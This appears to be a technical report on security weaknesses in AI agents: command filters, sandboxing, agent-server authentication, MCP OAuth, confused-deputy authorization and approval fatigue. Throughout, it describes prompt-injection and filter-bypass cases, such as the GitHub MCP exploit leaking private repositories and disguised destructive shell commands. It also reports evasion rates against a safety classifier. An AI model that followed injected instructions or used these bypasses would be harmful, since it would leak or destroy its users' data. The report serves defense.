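| Matches patterns in the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | opencode missed all 16 test commands, and Goose missed 22 of 23 |
| Splits the command into parts, then matches patterns | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | Cline missed 2 of 13, and Roo-Code missed 4 of 18 |
| Relies on a person's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once a setting removes the approval |
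| Runs commands in an isolated container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Host protected by default, but not in local mode |
| Analyzes the command as the shell would | Continue | No test command ran without permission in the default mode |

The "ten of 11" figure therefore includes both opencode's filter, which stopped nothing in the tests, and a container that works unless someone switches it off. Cline's result also depended on its settings. It missed 2 of 13 commands when it used lists of both permitted and forbidden commands, and 8 of 13 when it used only the forbidden list.

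The attacks also work only if the model writes the harmful command and nobody is in a position to stop it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers used for all the live tests, reliably refused a direct request to delete files but wrote the same command when it appeared to be part of routine work. A newer model might refuse more often, but the mismatch between the filter and the shell would remain. The lack of human oversight is common in automated build pipelines, where approval is often automatic by default, a researcher told SecurityWeek.

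Continue evaluates a command in five steps:

1. It splits the command into the same parts that the shell will use.
2. If the shell would replace any part with a variable's value, it asks the user.
3. It evaluates any command nested inside another, and never treats the outer command as safer than the inner one.
4. If the command sends its output to another interpreter, it asks the user.
5. It blocks a list of known destructive commands, even if the user's settings allow them.

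SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) states that Continue blocked every bypass the researchers tried, but Adversa's own account is more qualified. In the default mode, Continue blocked or asked the user about all 24 commands in the live test. In the automatic mode of its command-line version, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and the program stopped only the six on its blocked list. Most of the protection in the default mode therefore depends on the user reading the question and answering it well. Adversa also identifies two remaining gaps in Continue's analysis of commands, so calling the design "sound", as Adversa does, is too generous.

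Continue requires confirmation for many harmless commands, so a developer has to approve several of them in a typical session. Developers who tire of the prompts turn on the automatic mode, which removes most of the benefit of asking for confirmation.

In another of Adversa's live tests, the agent ran a project's ordinary test command after the attacker had edited the file that defines what the command does. Nothing in the command's text was disguised or dangerous. To detect the attack, even a guard that understood the shell perfectly would have had to read and understand every file the command used.

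### What each repair preserves and costs

Developers can remove the interpreter, restrict the arguments, list what the application may use, or confine the program that runs the model's output. These repairs protect different things and take away different functions:

| Repair | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the interpreter | The host's integrity, because nothing executes the model's text | Any task that needs free-form code or queries |
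| Typed arguments | The boundary between a value and a command | Requests that do not fit the defined fields |
| Allow-lists | Files and operations outside the list | Legitimate uses that nobody added to the list |
| Sandboxing | The host's files, credentials and other programs | Easy access to the user's real files and tools |

Removing the interpreter is the best choice when the task is narrow. For example, a developer can write the query that totals a customer's refunds once and give the model a tool that takes a customer number and a year. A malicious ticket then cannot turn the request into a different command, but it might still cause the tool to run for the wrong customer, which the application has to prevent with an authorization check. The drawback is that when an employee asks a question nobody foresaw, such as which weekday has the most refunds, the assistant cannot answer it until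 a developer adds a new tool.

Typed arguments are most useful when the valid values form a small set. If a ticket's priority must be one of four words, injected text can't put a command there. Types do less for a file path or the body of an email, where harmful values have the same type as harmless ones. The program also has to enforce the types. LangGraph declared some values as whole numbers, but this gave no protection because Python accepted text in their place.

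An allow-list works well for things the application can identify exactly, such as directories or SQLite's actions, but less well for shell commands, because one program can do many things. In the survey's live tests against Cline and Roo-Code, the user had permitted a common tool for finding files, and the attack used one of the tool's options to delete files. A list that also covered every option of every program would be safer, but someone would have to write it and keep it up to date.

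For an application meant to run model-written code, such as one that draws charts from a spreadsheet, a sandbox is usually the only one of these repairs that preserves the main function. It limits the damage a command can do, without checking whether the command is harmful. If an attacker deletes everything inside the sandbox, the company discards it and starts another. However, the sandbox does not protect the data inside it. An attacker can still leak a customer's spreadsheet if the sandbox has an open network connection, or delete a developer's only copy of a project.

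How much a sandbox hinders an agent depends on what the agent needs from outside it. Code that draws a chart needs one file and returns one image, so isolation barely affects it. A coding agent needs the project, its dependencies and often permission to publish changes, and an attacker could misuse each of these. Adversa suggests an easier but partial measure for such agents, starting them with a separate home directory that contains no keys or cloud credentials. The project remains exposed, and the agent can no longer do tasks that require those credentials, such as deploying a new version.

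## Authentication failures in agent servers and tool connections

A sandboxed agent still works for anyone who can start it. If its server does not ask callers to identify themselves, a stranger can set off the same tasks as an employee, at the company's expense. The support assistant's developers have four identities to establish:

- which user is calling the application, such as an employee or a customer
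- which application is calling a tool server, such as the one in front of the ticket database
- which server is answering, since the model will read the reply and the application may send credentials there
- which agent sent a message, if the assistant works with other agents

Getting one of these right does not guarantee that the others are right. For example, an employee can log in correctly to an application that then sends her credentials to an impostor's server.

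### PraisonAI's open server

PraisonAI includes an older web server for running agents, and its developers shipped that server with authentication switched off (CVE-2026-44338). *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) reports that the server's function for checking callers approved everyone whenever authentication was off, and that the "off" setting was hard-coded. A sample deployment file also opened the server to connections from any network without warning the operator.

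Because the server required no login, anyone who could reach it could list the configured agents and start the workflow that the operator had set up. If the workflow writes files, posts messages or queries internal data, it does so at a stranger's request and with the operator's credentials. Someone who repeats the request can also run up a large bill with the model provider. The maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), adds that the caller receives the workflow's results. For example, if the workflow summarizes the day's support tickets, a stranger can read the summary.

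The flaw alone did not let a caller instruct the agent, because the server ignored the text of the request and ran the same workflow every time. It could still help an attacker who had another way to influence the agent. For example, someone who had submitted a malicious ticket could start the triage immediately instead of waiting for an employee to start it.

GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on May 11, 2026. Three hours and 44 minutes later, a scanner requested the list of agents from a system that Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig, runs to detect such activity. The same scan tried common addresses for MCP servers. The scanner only confirmed that the login was missing and never started the workflow. This is good evidence of fast reconnaissance but weak evidence of actual abuse, although Clark presents it as part of a trend toward exploitation within hours.

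Abuse would be hard to find afterwards, because a stranger's request looks the same as a legitimate one in the application's log. Clark advises operators to check their bills from the model provider. The flaw affects versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and version 4.6.34 fixes it.

PraisonAI's newer server accepts connections only from the same machine by default. This is much safer, but a local connection does not prove who sent the request. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agent platform that treated every local request as an administrator's, so a malicious web page could act through a developer's browser.

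Nobody knows how many agent servers lack a login. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) gives a partial count for programs that run models. It reports 32,723 publicly reachable servers running Ollama and 1,221 running llama.cpp on July 4, 2026. People often use these two programs to run models on their own computers. Some of the servers may require a login, so these figures are an upper limit on the number of unprotected servers in that snapshot.

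### Langflow and code from anonymous callers

Langflow lets people build agents by connecting components on a screen. One of its functions checked user-written code by executing it. In versions before 1.3.0, the function did not require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run Python on it (CVE-2025-3248). The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, as Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) reports.

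GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describes the Langflow flaw as code injection but classifies it as CWE-306, missing authentication. Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different repairs. Requiring a login would keep out people without accounts, but every account holder could still run code on the server. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2025) notes that the vulnerable function also ran without a sandbox. A sandbox would have limited the damage either group could do.

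In March 2026 Langflow disclosed another flaw with a similar result (CVE-2026-33017). This time the missing login was intentional, because Langflow lets owners publish workflows for anyone to use, and the function that builds them has to accept anonymous callers. But according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the function also accepted a workflow definition from the caller, including Python code, and ran that code without a sandbox. Requiring a login would have prevented the anonymous use the function was meant to allow. A better repair is to build only what the owner has published, since a visitor has no reason to supply the definition.

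Sysdig set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys and recorded the first attempt to exploit them just under 20 hours after the advisory appeared. No exploit code was public yet, but the advisory had enough detail about the flaw for attackers to write their own. Over 48 hours, attacks came from six internet addresses, which may have belonged to only two or three operators. At least one attacker read the server's environment variables, where Langflow installations usually keep keys for models, databases and cloud accounts.

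These thefts were from decoys, so they show what attackers wanted but not how many real companies lost keys. CISA appears to have since listed this flaw too, based on a link in GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Langflow's 20 hours and PraisonAI's 3 hours and 44 minutes are not directly comparable, because attackers ran code on the Langflow decoys, whereas the PraisonAI scanner only looked for the flaw.

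According to Sysdig, organizations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch. Sysdig sells tools that detect attacks in progress, so it has an interest in presenting patching as too slow. Even so, if probing starts within a day, a server that requires a login from the start protects its users far better than a quickly released patch.

### Acting as any ServiceNow user with an email address

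PraisonAI and the first Langflow function did not authenticate callers. ServiceNow, a platform large companies use for internal support requests, checked callers' identities but accepted very weak proof (CVE-2025-12420). The security company AppOmni discovered the flaw.

Employees can also use ServiceNow's chatbot from outside programs such as Slack. When a message arrives from one of these programs, ServiceNow has to identify both the program and the person. The program presents a secret, which works like a password. ServiceNow then matches the person to a ServiceNow account, a step called account linking.

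ServiceNow shipped its connections for AI agents with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned the secret could pose as a trusted program at any company that had the connections active. Linking to a user's account required only an email address. An outsider with the secret and an employee's email address could therefore act as that employee without a password or a second login factor.

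AppOmni considers these two mistakes fairly harmless by themselves. The attacker could send messages in an employee's name, but the replies went to an address the attacker did not control. Serious damage was possible because ServiceNow also shipped an example agent that could create records in any table. AppOmni's researcher impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new account and give it administrator rights.

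The agent was set to ask for confirmation before each change. The researcher never saw these requests but could still answer them, because the agent accepted confirmation through the same chat. A confirmation request adds no protection if it relies on an identity check the attacker has already passed.

The vulnerability's official record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform*, classifies it as CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. That category fits the example agent, which had far more power than an example needs, but not the impersonation, which would have remained possible if ServiceNow had only removed the agent. Anyone searching the catalogue for authentication weaknesses would therefore miss one of the clearest authentication failures in an agent product. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* describes the vulnerability better, stating that an unauthenticated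 user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user is allowed to do.

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. Within a week ServiceNow had replaced the secrets and removed the agent, but customers who host the software themselves had to install updates. The record lists no known exploitation. AppOmni, which sells a product for securing ServiceNow's agents, calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far but doesn't compare it with other cases. Its advice to require a second factor when linking accounts is sound, because that would have stopped the impersonation even after the secret leaked.

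### How MCP identifies users and applications

The same questions arise when the assistant connects to its tools, and MCP has a standard way to handle them. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 28, 2026 revision. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, still described that revision as current in September. The rules use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password with the program. The program presents an access token, a string that the service accepts as proof of that permission.

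OAuth divides the work between three roles. The MCP client, inside the assistant, asks for access. The authorization server logs the user in and issues a token, which the MCP server accepts or rejects. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that the authorization server establishes who the user is and what they were granted, while the MCP server checks whether the token is valid for that server and whether its own policy allows the call.

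A first connection proceeds as follows:

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find out which authorization server it uses.
2. The client looks up that authorization server and records its exact identifier.
3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server, where the user logs in and approves the request. The request names the MCP server that the token is for.
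4. The authorization server sends a code back through the browser, and the client checks that it came from the expected place.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also proves that it is the program that began the process, so a stolen code is useless by itself.
6. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks it every time.

These rules are optional, so an MCP server without any login still conforms to the specification, as it did under the previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). They apply only to connections over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates directly with the client should instead take its credentials from its environment.

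The authorization process identifies the user better than it identifies the application. Under the preferred method, an application's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes a description of it. But an application on the user's computer usually receives the authorization code at a local address, and another program on that computer can claim the same identifier and receive a code in the same way. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says the published description alone cannot prevent this and recommends that authorization servers show an additional warning.

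An MCP server that acts as a proxy for another company's service can also make applications indistinguishable to that company. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a proxy that lets any application register with it but uses a single identifier with the other company. When a user first approves the connection, the other company's authorization server saves a cookie in the browser to remember the approval. An attacker then registers a malicious application with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the authorization server finds the cookie, recognizes the proxy's identifier and skips the approval screen. The attacker's application receives the authorization code and can act as the user. To prevent this, the proxy has to get the user's approval for each application before contacting the other company.

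### Which server is answering

An encrypted web connection can confirm that a client has reached the intended address, but not that the server there is trustworthy. This limitation matters more with MCP than with most uses of OAuth. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* points out that one MCP client connects to many servers, each of which may use a different authorization server that the client discovers at runtime.

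In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one of those authorization servers tries to make the client send that server a code that an honest server issued. The check in step 4 defends against this by comparing the identifier in the response with the one the client recorded. If they differ in any character, the client stops. However, authorization servers are advised but not required to include their identifier. If a server omits it and has not announced that it would send it, the client continues without the check. The Model Context Protocol project expects to make the identifier mandatory in a later revision.

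The discovery process also creates a risk, because in steps 1 and 2 the client follows web addresses supplied by a server it has no reason to trust yet. A malicious server can supply the address of a machine inside the company's network, or of the internal service that gives cloud programs their credentials. The client may then fetch data that outsiders could not reach and reveal some of it in an error message. The project recommends that clients refuse such addresses, including when an ordinary address redirects to one.

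### Why a token should work at only one server

A token's audience is the set of servers that it is meant for. If aud(T) is the audience of token T, the rule for a server S is:

S accepts T only if S ∈ aud(T)

Suppose the ticket server needs a customer's payment history from a billing service. The employee's token is for the ticket server, so aud(T) = {ticket server}. If the ticket server forwards that token, a billing service that checks the audience will reject it. Forwarding would work only if the billing service stopped checking. It would then also accept a token the employee had given to a calendar server, provided the billing service and the calendar server trust the same authorization server. Anyone who broke into the calendar server could use that token to read payment records.

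If the employee uses ten such services, a token stolen from one works only there when all of them check the audience, but may work at all ten when none does. Forwarding also makes it harder to trace who sent a request, because the billing service may log the employee's application as the sender when the ticket server sent it.

MCP therefore forbids a server from passing on a token it has received. The ticket server has to become an OAuth client of the billing service and obtain a separate token. This takes more work, but the billing service can then recognize the ticket server and limit what it may do.

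The scheme depends on the authorization server, which may ignore the client's request for a token issued to a specific audience. The MCP server must then verify in another way that the token is meant for it, or reject the token. A developer who wants the connection to work has a motive to drop the check instead. In a passage about published guides to MCP authorization, WorkOS describes the audience check as still widely omitted, along with the June 2025 requirement that clients name the server.

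A thief can use a stolen token at the server it was issued for, even if that server checks the token's audience correctly. Authorization servers should therefore issue access tokens that expire soon. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that this is inconvenient for agents, whose tasks can run for a long time. Clients can use a second credential, a refresh token, to obtain new access tokens without asking the user to log in again, but the refresh token is then more valuable to a thief than an access token.

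### Messages between agents

OAuth defines roles for users, applications and servers, but MCP has no separate role for an agent. If two agents run inside the same application and share its registration, a tool server cannot use the token to tell them apart. Agents that exchange messages need some other proof of identity.

Suppose the support assistant can ask a refund agent to approve payments, and receives the reply, "This is the refund agent. The payment is approved." This text doesn't establish who sent it, because a customer could write the same words in a ticket. An attacker can also make the message plausible enough to fool the model. Adding a password to the message would not help much, because the model would have to read it and an injected instruction could make the model reveal it. Ordinary code should therefore verify the sender before the message enters the prompt.

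Agents can authenticate messages by signing them. When a refund agent sends an approval to an assistant, its software uses a private key to compute a signature from the message, and the assistant's software verifies the signature with the matching public key. Verification fails if anyone has changed the message. The signature should also cover the recipient, the time and a number that the sender never reuses. Without these, an attacker could record a genuine approval and send it again for another refund.

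Another way is to give each running agent a workload credential. The platform that starts the refund agent confirms which program it is starting and issues it a credential that expires within minutes or hours. The agent presents the credential whenever it connects to the assistant. ServiceNow's connections for AI agents, which were meant to support messages between agents, instead used one unchanging secret shared by every customer.

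| | Signed message | Short-lived workload credential |
|---|---|---|
| What it authenticates | The message and its signer | The program making the connection |
| After another agent forwards the message | Anyone with the public key can still verify it | It identifies only the agent that forwarded it |
| If an attacker steals the secret | The attacker can sign messages until someone revokes the key | The attacker can connect until it expires |
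| Main burden | Distributing and revoking keys | A platform that can reliably identify the programs it runs |

For two agents that communicate directly, workload credentials are usually enough, and they leave fewer long-lived secrets to protect. Signatures are worth the extra effort when messages pass through several agents or when the assistant stores them, because an investigator can verify a signed approval months later. A system can also combine the two approaches by issuing each agent a signing key that expires. In every case, ordinary code should hold the keys, out of the model's reach, because an injected instruction could otherwise get a false message signed.

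### What a verified identity leaves open

A server that authenticates its clients may still give one client access to another's data. Ibrahim and colleagues tested llama.cpp with several correctly authenticated clients and found that one could restore a conversation the server had saved for another. The attack worked in all 200 trials because the server did not check whether the conversation belonged to the client requesting it. MCP servers can have the same flaw in how they handle the identifiers they issue in place of sessions. The protocol's guidance is to store each identifier with the user it belongs to, and to take that user's identity from the verified token rather than from anything the client supplies.

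A verified sender can also deliver hostile text, as when a logged-in customer submits a malicious ticket. An agent may do so because someone else has manipulated it. If the refund agent reads a forged invoice containing a hidden instruction and then approves the payment, its software will sign the approval as usual. The signature will correctly identify the refund agent as the sender, even though an attacker caused the approval.

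The low-water-mark rule from Biba's model also applies here. If the refund agent has integrity level 2 and the invoice has level 1, the agent's message should have level min(2, 1) = 1, even if a valid signature proves that the agent sent it. The refund agent's software could include that level in the signed message, so that the assistant's software can detect that the approval depends on an outsider's document. This works only if ordinary code calculates the level, because a hijacked model could output a false one.

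## Authorization when an agent acts on another party's request

When the refund agent pays a forged invoice, authorization fails even though every identity in the exchange is genuine. The agent is allowed to make payments, but it uses that permission on behalf of an outsider who has no such permission. This is the confused deputy problem, which engineers described before the web existed.

### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

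Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

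The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not state which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would not have protected other sensitive files, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people entitled to write there.

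Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorize its use. The customer would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file could not have passed a capability for that file.

### The same mistake in an agent

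Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the actor that chooses an agent's action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. In the support assistant, the model chooses the action, the employee requests the task, the framework holds the database key, and the ticket server receives the call. The server confirms that the key is valid for the record and returns the record, but nothing in the call shows that a sentence in a customer's ticket prompted the call.

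At Tymshare, the attacker ran the compiler himself. With a support assistant, an attacker only needs to write something the model will read, so the employee who runs the assistant may be honest. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the result as an authorized agent being put to an unintended use.

Capabilities therefore only partly solve the problem for agents. If the framework gives the assistant capabilities for two customers' records, injected text cannot make it open a third customer's records, but can still make it use the wrong one of its two capabilities.

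*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a confused deputy problem between agents, in which an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Signing requests doesn't prevent this, because a payment request can carry a valid signature even if the employee behind it had no right to order the payment.

### The user, the agent and the task

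A safer rule allows a call only if the user may perform the action, the agent may perform it, and the task needs it. If each set consists of pairs of an operation and a resource, such as reading one customer's record, the rule is

Allowed = User ∩ Agent ∩ Task

WorkOS uses the name "intersection rule" for limiting an agent to what both the user's permissions and the agent's own configured scope allow. NHIMG's *Delegated access for AI agents* adds that a system should calculate this overlap at each tool call. The rule becomes stricter if the task also limits what the agent may do.

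Suppose an employee asks the assistant to handle three new tickets. The assistant has a service account, which belongs to a program and not to a person, and this account can read 10,000 customer records. The employee may read 200 of those, and the tickets concern three of the 200. If a malicious ticket takes control of the assistant, the possible exposure depends on what the server checks:

| What the server checks | Records the assistant can read | Records the task does not need |
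|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10,000 | 9,997 |
| Agent and user | 200 | 197 |
| Agent, user and task | 3 | 0 |

Checking the user's permissions removes 98% of the exposure, and checking the task removes 98.5% of what is left. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that limiting a fooled agent to one record has "turned a breach into a log entry." That is too optimistic if the agent can change the record, because changing one customer's bank details can do more harm than reading 200 addresses. The sets therefore need to include operations as well as records.

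Each limit prevents a different failure. Without the user limit, the employee could ask the assistant for any of the other 9,800 records, much as Tymshare's customer used the compiler. The agent limit matters when the user has more power than the agent needs. WorkOS gives the example of an engineer with full access to a production system who uses an assistant for routine cleanup. The engineer is allowed to delete live copies of a database, but the assistant doesn't need that permission and could delete them if it misunderstood an instruction. The task limit protects the employee's other 197 records from a malicious ticket.

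A server that receives only the service account's identity cannot apply the user limit, because it cannot identify the user as someone entitled to 200 records. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) reports that teams often cannot say clearly whether an agent is acting under its own identity, the user's, or a mixture of the two.

Some products deliberately combine permissions differently. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure SRE Agent, which helps operate cloud systems, first checks whether its own roles allow an action. If they do not, it can ask to use a person's permissions, which only an administrator of the agent can lend. This is closer to a union than an intersection. The design suits scheduled jobs, which have no user present, but a person with fewer rights than the agent might use it to do things their own rights do not allow, unless another control prevents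 this.

The task limit is the hardest to set. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organizations assign permissions by role because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions when it assigns the work. But if a model calculates them after reading a malicious ticket, the attacker can influence both the limit and the action. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this design circular and requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output.

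The support assistant can avoid this problem because each customer logged in to submit a ticket. Ordinary code can take the three account numbers from the login records before the model reads anything. Open-ended tasks are harder. As *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains, an agent may find out which resource it needs only after looking at earlier results. The initial limit may be too narrow for the agent to finish the task or too wide to protect much.

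### A permitted action that nobody wanted

Even a correct intersection of permissions does not prove that the user wanted the action. Suppose one of the three tickets contains an instruction to mark it as urgent. The employee and the assistant are both allowed to set priorities, and triage requires it, so the call passes all three checks even though the employee never decided that the ticket was urgent. Another ticket might contain a request for the address of one of the other two customers. The assistant is allowed to read that customer's record, so it could include the address in its reply unless a separate rule limits what it may send to whom.

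Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it. They also distinguish information that may influence a decision from the authority to make it. For example, an agent can treat a customer's report of a two-day outage in a ticket as a good reason to raise the ticket's priority, but not as permission to disclose another customer's data.

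Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, divide the missing evidence into four conditions:

- The agent pursues an objective that the user authorized.
- Each action serves that objective.
- The instructions come from an authenticated source.
- Information moves only where permissions allow.

An instruction to delete a particular file can be ordinary cleanup or sabotage, depending on who gave it and why, but the permission to delete the file is the same in both cases.

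Ordinary access control can check much of the fourth condition. The third requires knowing which passage in the prompt led the model to act, which software can only infer from the workings of a neural network. Siu and colleagues therefore define an ideal function that identifies the passage, but they don't claim that anyone can build a perfect one. The intersection limits what a hijacked agent can do, but a separate mechanism has to establish what the user meant.

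### The GitHub MCP exploit

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent that had all of its user's permissions, with no limit based on the task. The agent, described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), was connected to GitHub, where programmers keep projects in public or private repositories. It used GitHub's official MCP server, which works through the user's own account, according to Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*.

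For a demonstration, the researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue, and the researchers put a malicious instruction in one such issue. The account's owner then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the instruction, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

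The server code worked as designed, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. Both the owner and the agent were allowed to read the private repositories and write to the public one, so checking their permissions would not have blocked any step. The only reason to refuse a step was that the task concerned the issues of one public repository.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) estimates how far the permissions of such a connection can exceed what a task needs. One common type of access token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them on all of the user's repositories. Summarizing one repository's issues takes two read-only tools and access to that repository. A token with only those permissions would have prevented the attack. But the user's next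 task might be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. Users who keep running into such limits have a strong reason to go back to the broad token.

Invariant Labs suggests restricting an agent to one repository per session, and sells software that can enforce this. The rule would have stopped the demonstration, but it would also block legitimate work across two repositories, such as moving a fix from a private project to its public version. Parkinson and colleagues instead propose that no session may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The session's history counts, so an agent that has read private files cannot escape the restriction by giving up access to them. Under this rule, the agent could have read the issue and the private repositories, but could not then have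 published anything. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and it depends on someone labeling data and tools correctly.

People usually grant an agent permissions one at a time, so they can miss the risks of combining them. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk by itself, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

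### Documents copied into a shared search index

An application can lose its permission checks without being attacked. For example, a company that wants its assistant to search all internal documents may copy them into one index. An indexing program logs in with an account that can read everything, splits the documents into passages, and stores the passages so that a search can find those closest in meaning to a question. The original file server checks every request against a list of who may open the document, but the index contains only the text unless the developer copies those lists too. Without them, anyone who can search the index can receive passages from files they are not allowed to open.

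OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a similar mistake that doesn't involve an index. A tool meant to read the current user's documents connects through an account that can read everyone's.

The copied access lists must be kept up to date, because permissions change. Zhou and Zhang warn that a cached result can remain available after a user has lost access to its source. An employee who moves to another department may still find the old department's files until the index is updated.

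The application can apply the permissions before or after the search. Suppose the index has one passage for each of the 10,000 customer records, the employee may read 200 of them, and the assistant wants the ten most relevant passages. Filtering before retrieval means searching only the 200 and returning the best ten. Filtering afterwards means taking the best ten of all 10,000 and removing those the employee may not read. If relevance is unrelated to permission, each result has a 2% chance of being one the employee may read, so on average only 0.2 of the ten remain. The probability that none remain is

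0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The search would have to fetch about 500 passages to keep ten on average. Employees mostly ask about records they work with, so the results would usually be better. But an assistant that filters results after the search can still miss a relevant document the employee is allowed to read.

If the filter runs after the search, it must still run before the passages enter the prompt. Filtering the finished answer is too late, because the model may have reworded a confidential passage in a way the filter cannot recognize. The application should also not report how many results it removed. An employee who searches for a rumored merger and sees that nine results are hidden can infer that confidential documents about it probably exist.

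Filtering afterwards lets the application check each of the ten results against the current permissions on the original file server, whereas filtering beforehand relies on copied permissions that may be out of date. A careful design narrows the search with the copied permissions and then checks the few results against the file server.

The application also has to consider who will read the answer. The employee may be allowed to see an internal note about a customer, but when the assistant drafts a reply to that customer, it should retrieve only passages the customer is allowed to see.

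### Excessive agency

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets an application perform damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused that output. An attacker may be responsible, but so may a badly worded request or a model's mistake. OWASP names three root causes and shows how to repair each in an assistant that only needs to summarize email:

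| Excess | Example | Repair for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | A tool for reading documents can also change and delete them | Use a tool that can only read mail |
| Permissions | An account meant for reading a database can also change it | Log in to the mail service with read-only access |
| Autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking | Require the user to review and send each message |

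Functions are what the model can call, and permissions are what the credentials behind those functions allow. Developers need to limit both. If they remove the function for deleting tickets but leave the credential with permission to delete them, the model may still delete tickets through another tool, such as one that runs any database query. Removing the permission is more reliable, because the database will reject the deletion whichever tool requests it.

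Excess permissions are common in ordinary software too. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Agents also use excess permissions when they have them. Parkinson and colleagues cite another study, covering 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

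Agent frameworks make it easier to limit which functions a model can call than to limit what each call does. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checked whether a call was authorized with the values the model supplied. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. The account number was in the correct format, but nothing checked who owned the account.

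The test used a fixed malicious call in place of a real model's output, so it shows what the framework does after an attack has led a model to make such a call. How often that happens depends on the model. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion benchmark, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. These were attempts in a closed test environment, and no other team has confirmed the figures. Still, the results suggest that a company should review its assistant's permissions before moving it to a cheaper model.

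### Asking the user

Limiting autonomy usually means asking a person to approve an action before the agent performs it. Approval can catch what the intersection misses, since the user knows whether they wanted the ticket marked as urgent. It might also have stopped the GitHub exploit. Claude Desktop, the program used in the demonstration, asks for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

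Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did not know which behavior it was studying. During each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

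Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had handled 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but people who approve quickly may get through more requests, which would exaggerate the decline. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was introducing a classifier that judges each action in the user's place. The experiment is good evidence that people miss obvious dangers in routine requests, but weaker evidence of how many they miss.

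The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%). On this evidence, asking a person about every command adds almost nothing to a good automatic check. But even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of the attacks that the safety organization Apollo Research designed to get past it.

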